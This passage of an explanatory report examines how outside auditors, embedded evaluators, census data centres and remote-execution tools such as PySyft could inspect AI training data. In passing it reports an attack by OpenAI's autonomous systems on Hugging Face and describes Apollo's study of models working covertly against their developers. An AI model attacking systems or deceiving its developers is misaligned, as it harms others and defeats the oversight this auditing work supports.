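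OpenAI disputed this account. It said that the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's settings, and that the change had removed folders and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. It saw no reason to think any files had been lost.

By either account, an outsider's evidence disappeared because the developer was running the machine that held it. A fairly easy remedy is to keep a copy of the results that the developer's engineers cannot change. Microsoft's inspectors are better protected because they can take their notes, including the counts and file names, away every evening.

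In 150 hours, a person reading 250 words a minute would get through about 2.25 million words, or roughly 3 million tokens. That is less than 0.01% of the post-training data for Olmo 3, and OpenAI probably uses far more. The newspapers could make progress only because they could search for the text of their own articles. An auditor who wants to know why a model flatters people would first need time to find out what to search for.

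### What inspection can establish

A copyright plaintiff needs to show that a developer copied a particular work, and finding the work in the training files provides most of that proof. How the work affected the model's behaviour can be a separate and much harder question. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta did not deny training on the plaintiffs' books, but when experts tried to make its Llama models reproduce them, the models produced no more than about 50 words of any book. The case did not depend on how the books influenced the models' ordinary answers, so that question remained largely unexplored.

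Inspectors also can't say much in public about what they found. Excerpts reach the court marked confidential, and parties usually black out the details before filing a public version. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case in which another court ordered an AI developer to produce training data, and even the security protocol was to be filed under seal. The law firm says courts are still working out which datasets are relevant and in what form developers should produce them.

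In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. These were users' conversations, not training data. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that touched on the plaintiffs' works. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. An auditor would likewise want a full sample of a developer's ratings, with identifying details removed, and not just the ratings the developer selected.

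If the auditor of the flattering assistant could use Microsoft's room, they should be able to count how often a flattering answer won, provided the files include ratings, and write the total in the notes. They could not test the "praise for the user" feature, because that requires running the passages through the model. Under the rules, they would get neither the model's weights nor a computer powerful enough to use them. They would also have to join a lawsuit to get in, and could not publish the count.

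### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Developers have also begun to offer embedded assessments, in which an outside organisation's staff work inside the developer's offices and examine its internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on other developers to do the same. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators' job would include assessing "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

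Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The same argument applies to flattery, since an auditor who sees only the finished assistant cannot tell when in training the habit appeared.

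OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR and Transluce are non-profit organisations that evaluate AI models, and Goodfire is the company that examined Olmo 3's preference data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. The access differs a good deal from one assessor to the next:

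| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI agreed to show |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could work covertly against their developer | Selected models, including unreleased ones; checkpoints (copies saved during training); "relevant training data"; test results; monitoring records; researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal activity, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform |
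| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning; selected tests; transcripts from earlier training and testing; safety documents |

In its general description of assessors' access, OpenAI says they may receive training data, depending on what each assessment needs. The terms Mowshowitz quotes explicitly mention training data for only one of the four assessors, Apollo, and then only the "relevant" part. That restriction could cause trouble because an auditor often cannot tell which data is relevant until after searching the rest, as Goodfire's search for the source of Olmo 3's fan fiction habit showed.

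The transcripts promised to METR and Transluce may be more useful than they sound, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own scored attempts, so transcripts of those attempts are training data. If the scores are attached, auditors could check directly whether flattering answers earned higher rewards. They could not see what the model had learned from web pages, licensed archives or worked examples before that run began, and a small sample could miss rare patterns.

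### The terms of a stay

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually complete account of the pilot's conditions. The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December 2026. Transluce and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what it got, and how any refusals affected its conclusions.

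OpenAI sees Transluce's final report before release and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one of them. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

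The second limit would matter to an auditor studying causes. A developer may train several versions of an assistant and release only one. Suppose an unreleased version flattered users much less than the released one, and the two had been trained on different ratings. Comparing them would provide good evidence that the ratings caused the difference, but under these terms Transluce could tell the committee about it and not the public.

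Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, with defined limits on access. They plan to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

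The rules about conversations are tighter. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This restriction could be an obstacle for an audit of training data, because documentation seldom records why somebody chose a dataset or how raters understood their instructions, and an employee's informal remark might be the only evidence.

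Goodfire, by contrast, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who are supposed to use the findings to fix problems, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. A company that helps a developer debug its training may well get close to the data, and may do more to improve the model than any outside critic. But its work does little to reassure the public, because the developer is its main audience.

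### Why critics say it isn't employee-like

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from other researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

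Von Arx cares about this because employees point out what an evaluator has missed. That reason applies especially to training data. An outsider can search only for the files they know about, and whoever commissioned a forgotten batch of ratings is the person most likely to mention it.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

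Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he says they do not meet Altman's promise. That seems fair. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to ordinary employment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require some redactions.

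It is less clear whether this extends to training data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly, and says the company is giving evaluators deep access to its information instead. "Training information" could mean the datasets themselves, or it could mean the methods, quantities or mixture proportions, which a competitor would also like to know. Amodei's phrase about training pipelines and processes is ambiguous in the same way, since a person can study a pipeline in detail without reading the data that goes through it.

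METR's first published assessment under these conditions examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and did not need the datasets. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took METR's staff the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

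At 40 hours a week, that comes to about 1,100 hours, seven times what the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent on OpenAI's data by late November 2024. The comparison is crude, but it suggests an embedded team could have time for a serious search of training data if the developer allowed one.

Gyges objects to the whole arrangement, arguing that METR has too few people and too many social ties to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Gyges replies that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority. He published this in September, before METR's report appeared. The report does show that METR can reach conclusions Anthropic might find uncomfortable, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority. If Anthropic refused to open a dataset, METR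 could publicise the refusal or leave, but no judge would settle the dispute.

### The fight over publication

An auditor can get deep access and still have trouble sharing what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

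Both companies had tried to keep more control than this. In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

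Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that the labs' demands for strict control lasted until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Firms new to the work need Anthropic's approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally removes only confidential details and that evaluators may disclose any heavy redaction. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

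Developers' fear of leaks is reasonable, because someone who has spent four months reading a developer's data mixtures will still remember them after moving to a competitor. A short ban on such moves seems a modest condition for access. Developers have a weaker case for observing evaluators at work. Microsoft's lawyers accepted a rule that they could watch for copying only from outside the room, which protects the data without revealing what the inspectors are interested in. An embedded evaluator could ask for the same rule.

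Reuters also quotes a person who points out that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. For training data, the overlap varies a lot with the question an auditor is asking. A recipe for mixing web pages, code and licensed text would help a competitor build a better model, but the finding that raters preferred flattering answers 80 per cent of the time would help very little, beyond warning the competitor about the problem. An auditor could reasonably let the company redact the recipe but insist on the right to publish agreed counts.

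Even heavily redacted, Transluce's reports are more public than anything the newspapers' inspectors can produce. But the newspapers can ask a judge to overrule unreasonable objections, while Transluce can appeal no further than a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Proposed standards

Because each developer now negotiates its own terms, several groups have tried to define what a proper assessment would require. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* in September 2026, before OpenAI signed its agreements. Its eight contributors include Casper and Tlaie, who had both argued for deeper access in earlier papers. The paper recommends that developers start at once, that assessments run continuously, and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear route for escalating problems.

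OpenAI's pilots fall short of continuous assessment. Transluce's lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, though Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. One-off audits work especially poorly for training data because developers keep adding to it, so an auditor who checked the ratings in December would miss a batch that arrived in February.

GovAI wants assessments to cover at least monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, security controls on those agents, and whether models behave as intended. Training data is not a separate area. An evaluator might need it to explain why a model misbehaves, but a developer could cover all three areas without anyone examining it. These priorities make sense for people worried about a dangerous model escaping control, but are less useful to someone who wants to know why an ordinary assistant flatters its users.

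The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Its main value for training data may be making reports comparable. If every evaluator stated in the same format what they had asked to see and what they were shown, readers could quickly tell whether a claim about a model's training rested on the data or on the developer's description of it.

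*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" run from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous checking that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The paper proposes AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

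At the lowest level, an auditor of training data might read the developer's documentation, look at a sample of the ratings and accept both as accurate. At the highest, the auditor would have to choose the sample and also obtain proof that the files were the ones used in training. Neither the lawsuits nor the embedded assessments provide for such proof. Microsoft need only produce the data as it ordinarily keeps it. It also reserves the right to add more if it finds any, an admission that it may not know where all the data is.

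## How do census research data centers let outsiders work with confidential records?

The US Census Bureau has a standing system for letting approved outsiders analyse confidential records, whereas the newspapers and Microsoft had to write rules for a single locked room, and each embedded evaluator negotiated its own terms. The bureau opened a research data centre in Boston in 1994 and has since built a national network with common procedures. An AI developer could copy many of those procedures. But the centres rely on a criminal law and on a fairly friendly relationship between the researcher and the data holder, and an auditor of a commercial model may have neither.

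### What the centres hold, and the law behind them

The network, now called the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, had 20 sites, about 700 researchers and more than 200 projects when the Census Bureau (2015) opened its Wisconsin site. The Census Bureau now reports 40 sites and over 50 partner organisations. Most sites are on university campuses or in Federal Reserve Banks.

Researchers can study individual answers to censuses and surveys of households and businesses, as well as records that link workers to their employers. Some projects also use tax or Social Security records. *Partner and Collaborating Agencies* (Census Bureau) lists seven federal agencies that provide data directly, including the National Center for Health Statistics. It also explains that the bureau wants outside researchers because they can find mistakes in its records. Those records reflect many decisions about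 definitions, coding and editing, and some mistakes come to light only when a skilled analyst works closely with the data.

Title 13 of the US Code governs the Census Bureau's records. Section 9 allows only statistical uses, forbids publishing anything that identifies a person or business, and lets only sworn staff see individual records. It also bars the use of census reports in court without the consent of the person or business concerned. Section 23 lets the government swear in temporary staff, including employees of private organisations, to help with the bureau's work. The bureau uses this provision to give outside researchers Special Sworn Status. Section 214 makes it a crime for them to disclose what they see.

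### From proposal to publication

Suppose an economist wants to know whether factories pay lower wages after a takeover. She starts by sending a two- or three-page outline to the administrator of her nearest centre. She then applies formally through a website that 16 statistical agencies share. In the application, she lists the datasets she needs, explains why public data won't do, writes out the equations she plans to estimate and describes the results she hopes to take out of the centre.

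Under the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), a project can't have a legal, regulatory or commercial purpose, and a proposal shouldn't recommend specific policies. The bureau may turn down sensitive topics, and it bars researchers from bringing in data that reveals anyone's party affiliation.

The economist must also show that her project will mainly benefit the bureau, in at least one of 13 listed ways. Because her data includes tax information, she needs two of these benefits and the approval of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). She can easily provide the first by offering new estimates that describe the population, as most proposals do. For the second, she could compare the bureau's register of businesses with outside records of takeovers and document the takeovers the register missed, as earlier projects have done. The *Proposal Review Guidelines* of the bureau's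 Center for Economic Studies, archived in 2008, already gave a project's benefit to the bureau more weight than its scientific merit.

Approval takes months. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* promises a decision within 12 weeks, though other agencies' reviews can add to that. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) gives an expected range of 12 to 24 weeks. The economist can submit her background check only after approval, and it involves fingerprints and an interview and takes at least another three or four months. She must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years and belong to an institution based there. Finally, she takes a lifelong oath of confidentiality.

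The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources* explains that the records stay on servers in Bowie, Maryland, while an economist at the research centre uses a terminal that can only display what the servers send and pass on her typing. She has standard statistical software but no internet. Cameras monitor the room, and the bureau logs her activity.

Outputs are checked more strictly than in Microsoft's room, where the newspapers' inspectors leave each evening with their notes and counts. The economist can't take out even a handwritten note. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) forbids her to discuss specific uncleared results with her own co-authors outside the secure facilities. To release a table, she submits it with details of the people or firms behind each number. The administrator checks it, then a disclosure officer does, and the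 process takes about six weeks. Results that show only whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant can go through a faster process.

The reviewers look for numbers that rest on too few people or firms, or that one large firm dominates. *The Researcher Handbook* (Census Bureau, 2026) describes a test for dominance called the p-percent rule. If *T* is a published total, *x₁* the largest firm's share of it and *x₂* the second largest's, the total reveals too much when:

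T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The rule is meant to stop a business from using its own figures to estimate a rival's too closely. If three factories have payrolls of $60 million, $30 million and $2 million, the total is $92 million. The owner of the second factory can subtract its own $30 million and conclude that the largest payroll is at most $62 million, which is 3.3 per cent above the true figure. If *p* were 10, the bureau would withhold the total because that estimate is within 10 per cent of the true figure. The bureau keeps some of its thresholds secret.

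The bureau checks that the economist's results are safe to release and belong to the approved project, but it doesn't have to agree with them. Once the bureau has cleared the results, she can publish them with a disclaimer that her views are not the bureau's. In return, she must give the bureau a working paper, a technical report that would let others repeat the work, and an account of the benefits she delivered. The bureau holds back her final results until she has provided that account.

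By official estimates, the approvals and the first output check take seven to eleven months, not counting the time the researcher spends writing the proposal and doing the analysis. That is tolerable for research projects, which typically run three to five years, but an auditor on the same timetable might finish after the developer had replaced the model.

### Penalties, costs and complaints

The handbook warns that disclosure can bring a fine of up to $250,000, five years in prison, or both. Section 214 sets the fine at $5,000, and the Congressional Research Service says only that a general law on fines might allow the higher figure.

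The bureau also has milder penalties for researchers who release results without clearance, if those results would have passed review. A first offence leads to a suspension and a warning letter, usually copied to the researcher's head of department. The second brings a one-year ban on new projects and the third a lifetime ban. If a researcher reveals protected information, the bureau suspends their sworn status at once and can refer the case for prosecution. Two breaches at one centre within a year may lead to its closure.

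The handbook gives no figures for breaches or sanctions, so it is hard to judge how well these rules have worked. The network's growth suggests that agencies trust it, but is weak evidence that nothing has leaked. The benefits are easier to see. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow used factory records at the Berkeley centre for a well-known 2009 study of why some countries are more productive than others. They estimated that China could raise its manufacturing productivity by 30 to 50 per cent if it spread capital and labour across its factories as efficiently as the United States did. They could not have made that comparison from published industry totals.

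Cost is a common complaint. America's DataHub (2023) explains that host institutions provide the space and reimburse the bureau for the administrator, who also helps nearby institutions that pay dues. Access fees vary by site, so a researcher at a poorer or more remote university may pay more. Anyone who wants to link their own records about people to the bureau's can expect to pay at least $25,000 per dataset.

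Remote access has eased the travel problem for some. Experienced researchers can work from an approved room at home, which the administrator inspects by video at least once a year. The Census Bureau's guidance conflicts on which data they can use there. In April 2025, its *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* allowed remote work with most data that mixes survey answers with tax information, but the application guidance revised in June 2026 excludes such data. Several agencies, including the National Center for Health Statistics, don't allow remote work at all.

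The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), a policy that took effect on 4 June, could increase demand for the centres. Under the policy, the Census Bureau can protect new public statistics only by making them coarser or withholding them, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (APDU, 2026), from the Association of Public Data Users. That rules out the kind of random noise the bureau added to the 2020 Census. Outside researchers' reports from the centres may still use other methods, according to the bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

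If the public tables lose detail, more people will need the restricted records. APDU objects that a rural official who wants local figures may have no centre nearby and no staff to send. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* adds that hiring restrictions and tight budgets may limit how many researchers the bureau can admit. An AI audit scheme that copied these centres would also need money for administrators and reviewers, or it would mainly serve well-funded auditors near the developers' offices.

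### HathiTrust and research without reading

Census records are mostly numbers and short answers. The closest precedent for copyrighted text is HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries that holds scans of about 18 million volumes, many of them still in copyright. At 350 pages a volume and 400 words a page, the collection contains roughly 2.5 trillion words, more than half the size of Olmo 3's pretraining text.

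In 2011 Indiana University and the University of Illinois launched the HathiTrust Research Center so that scholars could analyse HathiTrust's collection by computer. The center permits "non-consumptive" research, in which programs process whole books but nobody reads or displays a substantial part of a copyrighted one. The term comes from a proposed settlement between Google and authors over the scanning of library books. A judge rejected the settlement that same year.

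The center's main tool for protected books was the data capsule, a virtual machine with two modes. In maintenance mode, a researcher could go online and install software but couldn't open the books. In secure mode, the researcher could open the books but had no connection to the wider internet. The researcher put any results in a special folder, and staff checked them before release. Researchers could normally export word counts and statistical models, but they couldn't export long passages. The center also published word counts for each page of more than 17 million volumes. Researchers could study these freely, and because the counts left out the order of the words, nobody could reconstruct the text.

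Two rulings by the federal appeals court in New York support this approach. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the court held that the libraries could copy whole books to build a search engine that told users which pages contained a term and how often, without showing any text. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), it allowed Google to show short snippets of text, partly because Google had limited them. Neither case involved data capsules, but a capsule that releases only counts shows the public less than Google's snippets did.

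An auditor could do much of the work on the "praise for the user" feature this way. A table of how strongly the feature responded in each file is close to a list of search hits. Even the labelling could be largely non-consumptive, because the language model that reads the example passages could run inside the capsule and release only the label and its score. A person would still have to check some of the passages, but reading short extracts from a few dozen documents seems more like reading Google's snippets than reading a book.

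The two rulings concerned books that libraries had lawfully acquired, so they offer little legal protection for pirated copies like those in *Bartz*. They also cover only copyright. HathiTrust doesn't have to hide which books it holds, and most of its authors wrote for the public, but a developer's files may include private chats and ratings kept secret for commercial reasons.

### Where an AI developer differs

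The comparison with a developer looks like this:

| | Census centres | HathiTrust | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Households, businesses and government records | Library books | Websites, publishers, users, paid writers and other models |
| Is the holder under examination? | Only the quality of its data | No | Yes |
| What the user wants to publish | Estimates about groups | Counts and statistical models | Counts and some passages |
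| Computing | Ordinary statistical software | A modest virtual machine | The model's weights and specialised chips |
| Penalty for a leak | Prison, a fine or a ban | Loss of access, possible copyright claim | Mainly a claim for breach of contract |

The most important difference is that an auditor examines the organisation that holds the data. The Census Bureau welcomes evidence that its business register misses takeovers, because it helps the bureau improve the register. A developer may welcome evidence of flattery for the same reason. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, which mostly informs OpenAI's own researchers, would easily pass a benefit test. But a finding that managers knew the ratings rewarded flattery and used them anyway could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. If the developer chose which proposals were beneficial, it could refuse to let anyone investigate this.

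The bureau tells researchers in its handbook that it swears them in "to further its agenda" and that nobody has a right to be admitted. Proposals must also help it maintain public trust. If a developer applied the same conditions, it could reject an adversarial audit without breaking its own rules. If it also copied the bureau's ban on data about political affiliation unchanged, that could stop an auditor from checking whether ratings favoured answers that pandered to conservatives or liberals.

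The census rules have a separate route for auditors, which is a better model than the research route. The bureau can grant Special Sworn Status when federal law requires someone to audit, inspect or investigate its activities. The auditor's authority comes from that law and doesn't depend on the bureau approving a proposal. A statute on AI training data could likewise require developers to admit accredited auditors, and require the auditors to take a similar oath.

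Auditors also need more freedom to change direction than census researchers have. A census researcher can pursue only the approved project, and the bureau rarely approves expansions and never approves more than two. Under census rules, Goodfire might have needed new approval to follow Olmo 3's fan fiction habit from the preference data into the worked examples. An audit agreement could cover a question, such as why the assistant flatters users, and give auditors access to every dataset that might help answer it.

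The rules on output would need to change too. The bureau treats even the fact that someone appears in its data as confidential, but an auditor may have to report whether a particular archive or website was in the training data. The bureau also requires extra review for more than 5,000 estimates from one sample, or more than one for every 30 people or firms. If each pair of answers counted as one record, 150,000 pairs would allow 5,000 estimates without extra review, far more than the flattery audit needs. The p-percent rule could also apply, for instance to stop a figure on licensed news text from revealing how much one dominant publisher supplied.

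The size of the training data is less of an obstacle than the computing power some tests need. HathiTrust shows that institutions can index trillions of words, and an ordinary server could count how often flattering answers won. Testing the praise feature or tracing influence also requires the model's weights and specialised chips. Developers already have both, so it makes more sense to build the secure environment on their systems than to move everything to a university.

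### What a contract could change, and what would need a law

A contract could reproduce most of a census centre's daily routine, including the terminal, the activity logs, the training and the ban on taking out notes. To fix some of the weaknesses, the developer and the auditor could also agree on a deadline of, say, ten working days for output checks and appoint an outside reviewer to do them. The reviewer would judge only whether a result exposed protected text, personal details or a trade secret, so the developer couldn't block a finding just because it was embarrassing.

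Only a legislature can create a crime. The threat of prison reassures strangers who have no contract with the researcher, which matters when the data includes millions of users' chats. Stealing trade secrets is already a federal crime, but prosecutors have to prove that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner. An auditor who passed a developer's data recipe to a rival could face charges under that law, but probably not one who carelessly told a friend about a user's depression. In the second case, the developer might have only a claim for breach of contract.

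A statute would also be needed to force an unwilling developer to open its files, to override a publisher's licence that forbids inspection, and to keep an auditor's notes out of other people's lawsuits. Developers would value having the notes protected, because a private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't stop a court from ordering the auditor to hand over evidence. Title 13 gives households and businesses similar protection, which encourages them to answer honestly. But authors and newspapers would have good reason to object if an auditor found their work in the training data and the law kept the finding from them. A narrower rule could protect the auditor's notes but let authors and newspapers get the same evidence directly from the developer.

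Some differences would remain under any American statute. Such a law couldn't exempt conversations from the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. Text is also harder to summarize than survey data. An economist can describe ten thousand factories with one average without weakening her argument, but readers can't judge the label "praise for the user" without seeing some of the sentences it describes. If those sentences come from private chats, the auditor may have to paraphrase or imitate them, and readers will have to trust that the new versions are faithful to the originals.

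## Can auditors send their analysis to the data instead of seeing it?

With remote execution, an auditor writes a program, the developer runs it on the training data, and only approved results come back. The auditor never sees the records. A researcher at a census centre, by contrast, works with individual records on a screen, and the safeguards mainly stop her from taking them away. Remote execution works well for counts and scores, but naming a feature this way is harder because someone or something has to read the examples.

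### From mock data to released result

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, builds PySyft, a free software library for remote execution. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* set out the procedure in 2023. For the flattering assistant, it would go like this:

1. The developer provides mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but invented contents. Each mock record might hold a request, two answers and a mark showing which answer won.
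2. The auditor writes a program that picks out pairs with one flattering and one plain answer, and counts how often the flattering one won.
3. The auditor tests the program on the mock data until it runs without errors.
4. The developer reads the program and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes.
5. The developer's computers run the approved program on the real data.
6. The developer checks the results and releases them to the auditor.

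A developer could instead build a fixed online service for auditors, but it would support only the analyses the developer had foreseen. With mock data, an auditor can write almost any analysis without travelling to a secure room.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the video platform Dailymotion tried this in 2023. Outside researchers asked whether its recommendation system favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved their code and ran it on its own records, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the records, the two sides avoided a long legal review.

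Mock data shows an auditor the format of the real records but not the patterns in them. An auditor could not learn from invented answers, for example, that raters preferred answers that open with a compliment and then restate the question. The auditor could also practise on Olmo 3's public preference data, which at least contains real flattery.

### Searching 200,000 hidden documents

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenMined to test remote execution on a language model's training data. EleutherAI held a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents, and an outside evaluator used PySyft to search it. The dataset combined part of Falcon-RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages; OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers; and a non-public dataset from the UK's AI Safety Institute with a lot of material on biology.

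The evaluator wanted to know whether the training data contained information about particular biological agents. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* explains that three fairly harmless agents stood in for dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The search used TF-IDF, a standard method that ranks a document higher if a search term appears often in that document but in few others.

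Precision is the share of flagged documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search found:

| What the evaluator searched for | Recall | Precision | Share of the dataset flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soil bacterium ("subtilis") | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |
| The flu virus ("influenza") | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| The respiratory virus ("RSV") | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |

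The search flagged roughly 60 documents, though the shares in the last column imply a higher total unless the searches returned many of the same documents. EleutherAI's staff read them and gave the evaluator only a summary. "Subtilis" worked best, probably because people write the name in fewer ways. Many of the documents the search missed were about products and laboratory reagents.

The low precision matters because the evaluator couldn't read the results and, given only the counts, would not have known how far off they were. The true number of relevant documents is the number flagged, multiplied by precision and divided by recall. For "subtilis", the false positives and missed documents cancel out, so the count is about right. For "RSV" the count is about five and a half times too high, and for "influenza" nearly three times.

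The organisers could calculate precision and recall only because they had a list of the relevant documents. Nobody would have such a list for a commercial developer's data. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure a method's accuracy before they send it. That helps, but the results may not carry over, because if a search makes the same number of mistakes in a dataset with fewer relevant documents, its precision falls. An auditor counting flattering answers would face the same problem, since the program has to classify each answer as flattering or not. One remedy is for a neutral person to read a random sample of the pairs inside the secure environment and report how often the program was wrong.

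In the demonstration, the evaluator also had no proof that EleutherAI had run the approved code on the promised data. This mattered little because the two were partners, but a developer with something to hide could run the code on a cleaned copy of the data or make up the answer. EleutherAI lists solving this problem as a priority for future work.

### Fifty-eight million patient records

OpenSAFELY has used remote execution on a far larger scale. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine developed it in 2020 to study COVID-19 using family doctors' records in England. By December 2024 it covered 58 million patient records and had supported 181 projects and 86 published papers, according to OpenSAFELY (2024). *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service* (2025) reported 200 approved COVID-19 projects and over 90 papers. Since 2025, researchers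 have also been able to use it to study other health topics.

OpenSAFELY leaves patient records in the data centres of the companies that already store them for doctors. Researchers write their code using dummy data, and OpenSAFELY sends it to the records and runs it automatically. Researchers can view the resulting tables and graphs inside the secure environment, but not the records. Before any result leaves, at least two trained people who have passed an exam check it for details that could identify a patient. Most requests take less than a week, compared with about six weeks at a census centre.

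OpenSAFELY removes names from the records but doesn't rely on that for protection, because a snooper could still find a celebrity's file by searching for facts already in the news. A snooper could identify chatbot users from their conversations in the same way.

OpenSAFELY's most unusual feature is its openness. By its own account, anyone can see who asked to run code on the records and when, and who released the results. Researchers must publish their code when they publish their results, or within 12 months of running it if they never finish the project. Doctors' organisations and a privacy group that had objected to earlier national schemes for sharing these records supported this one.

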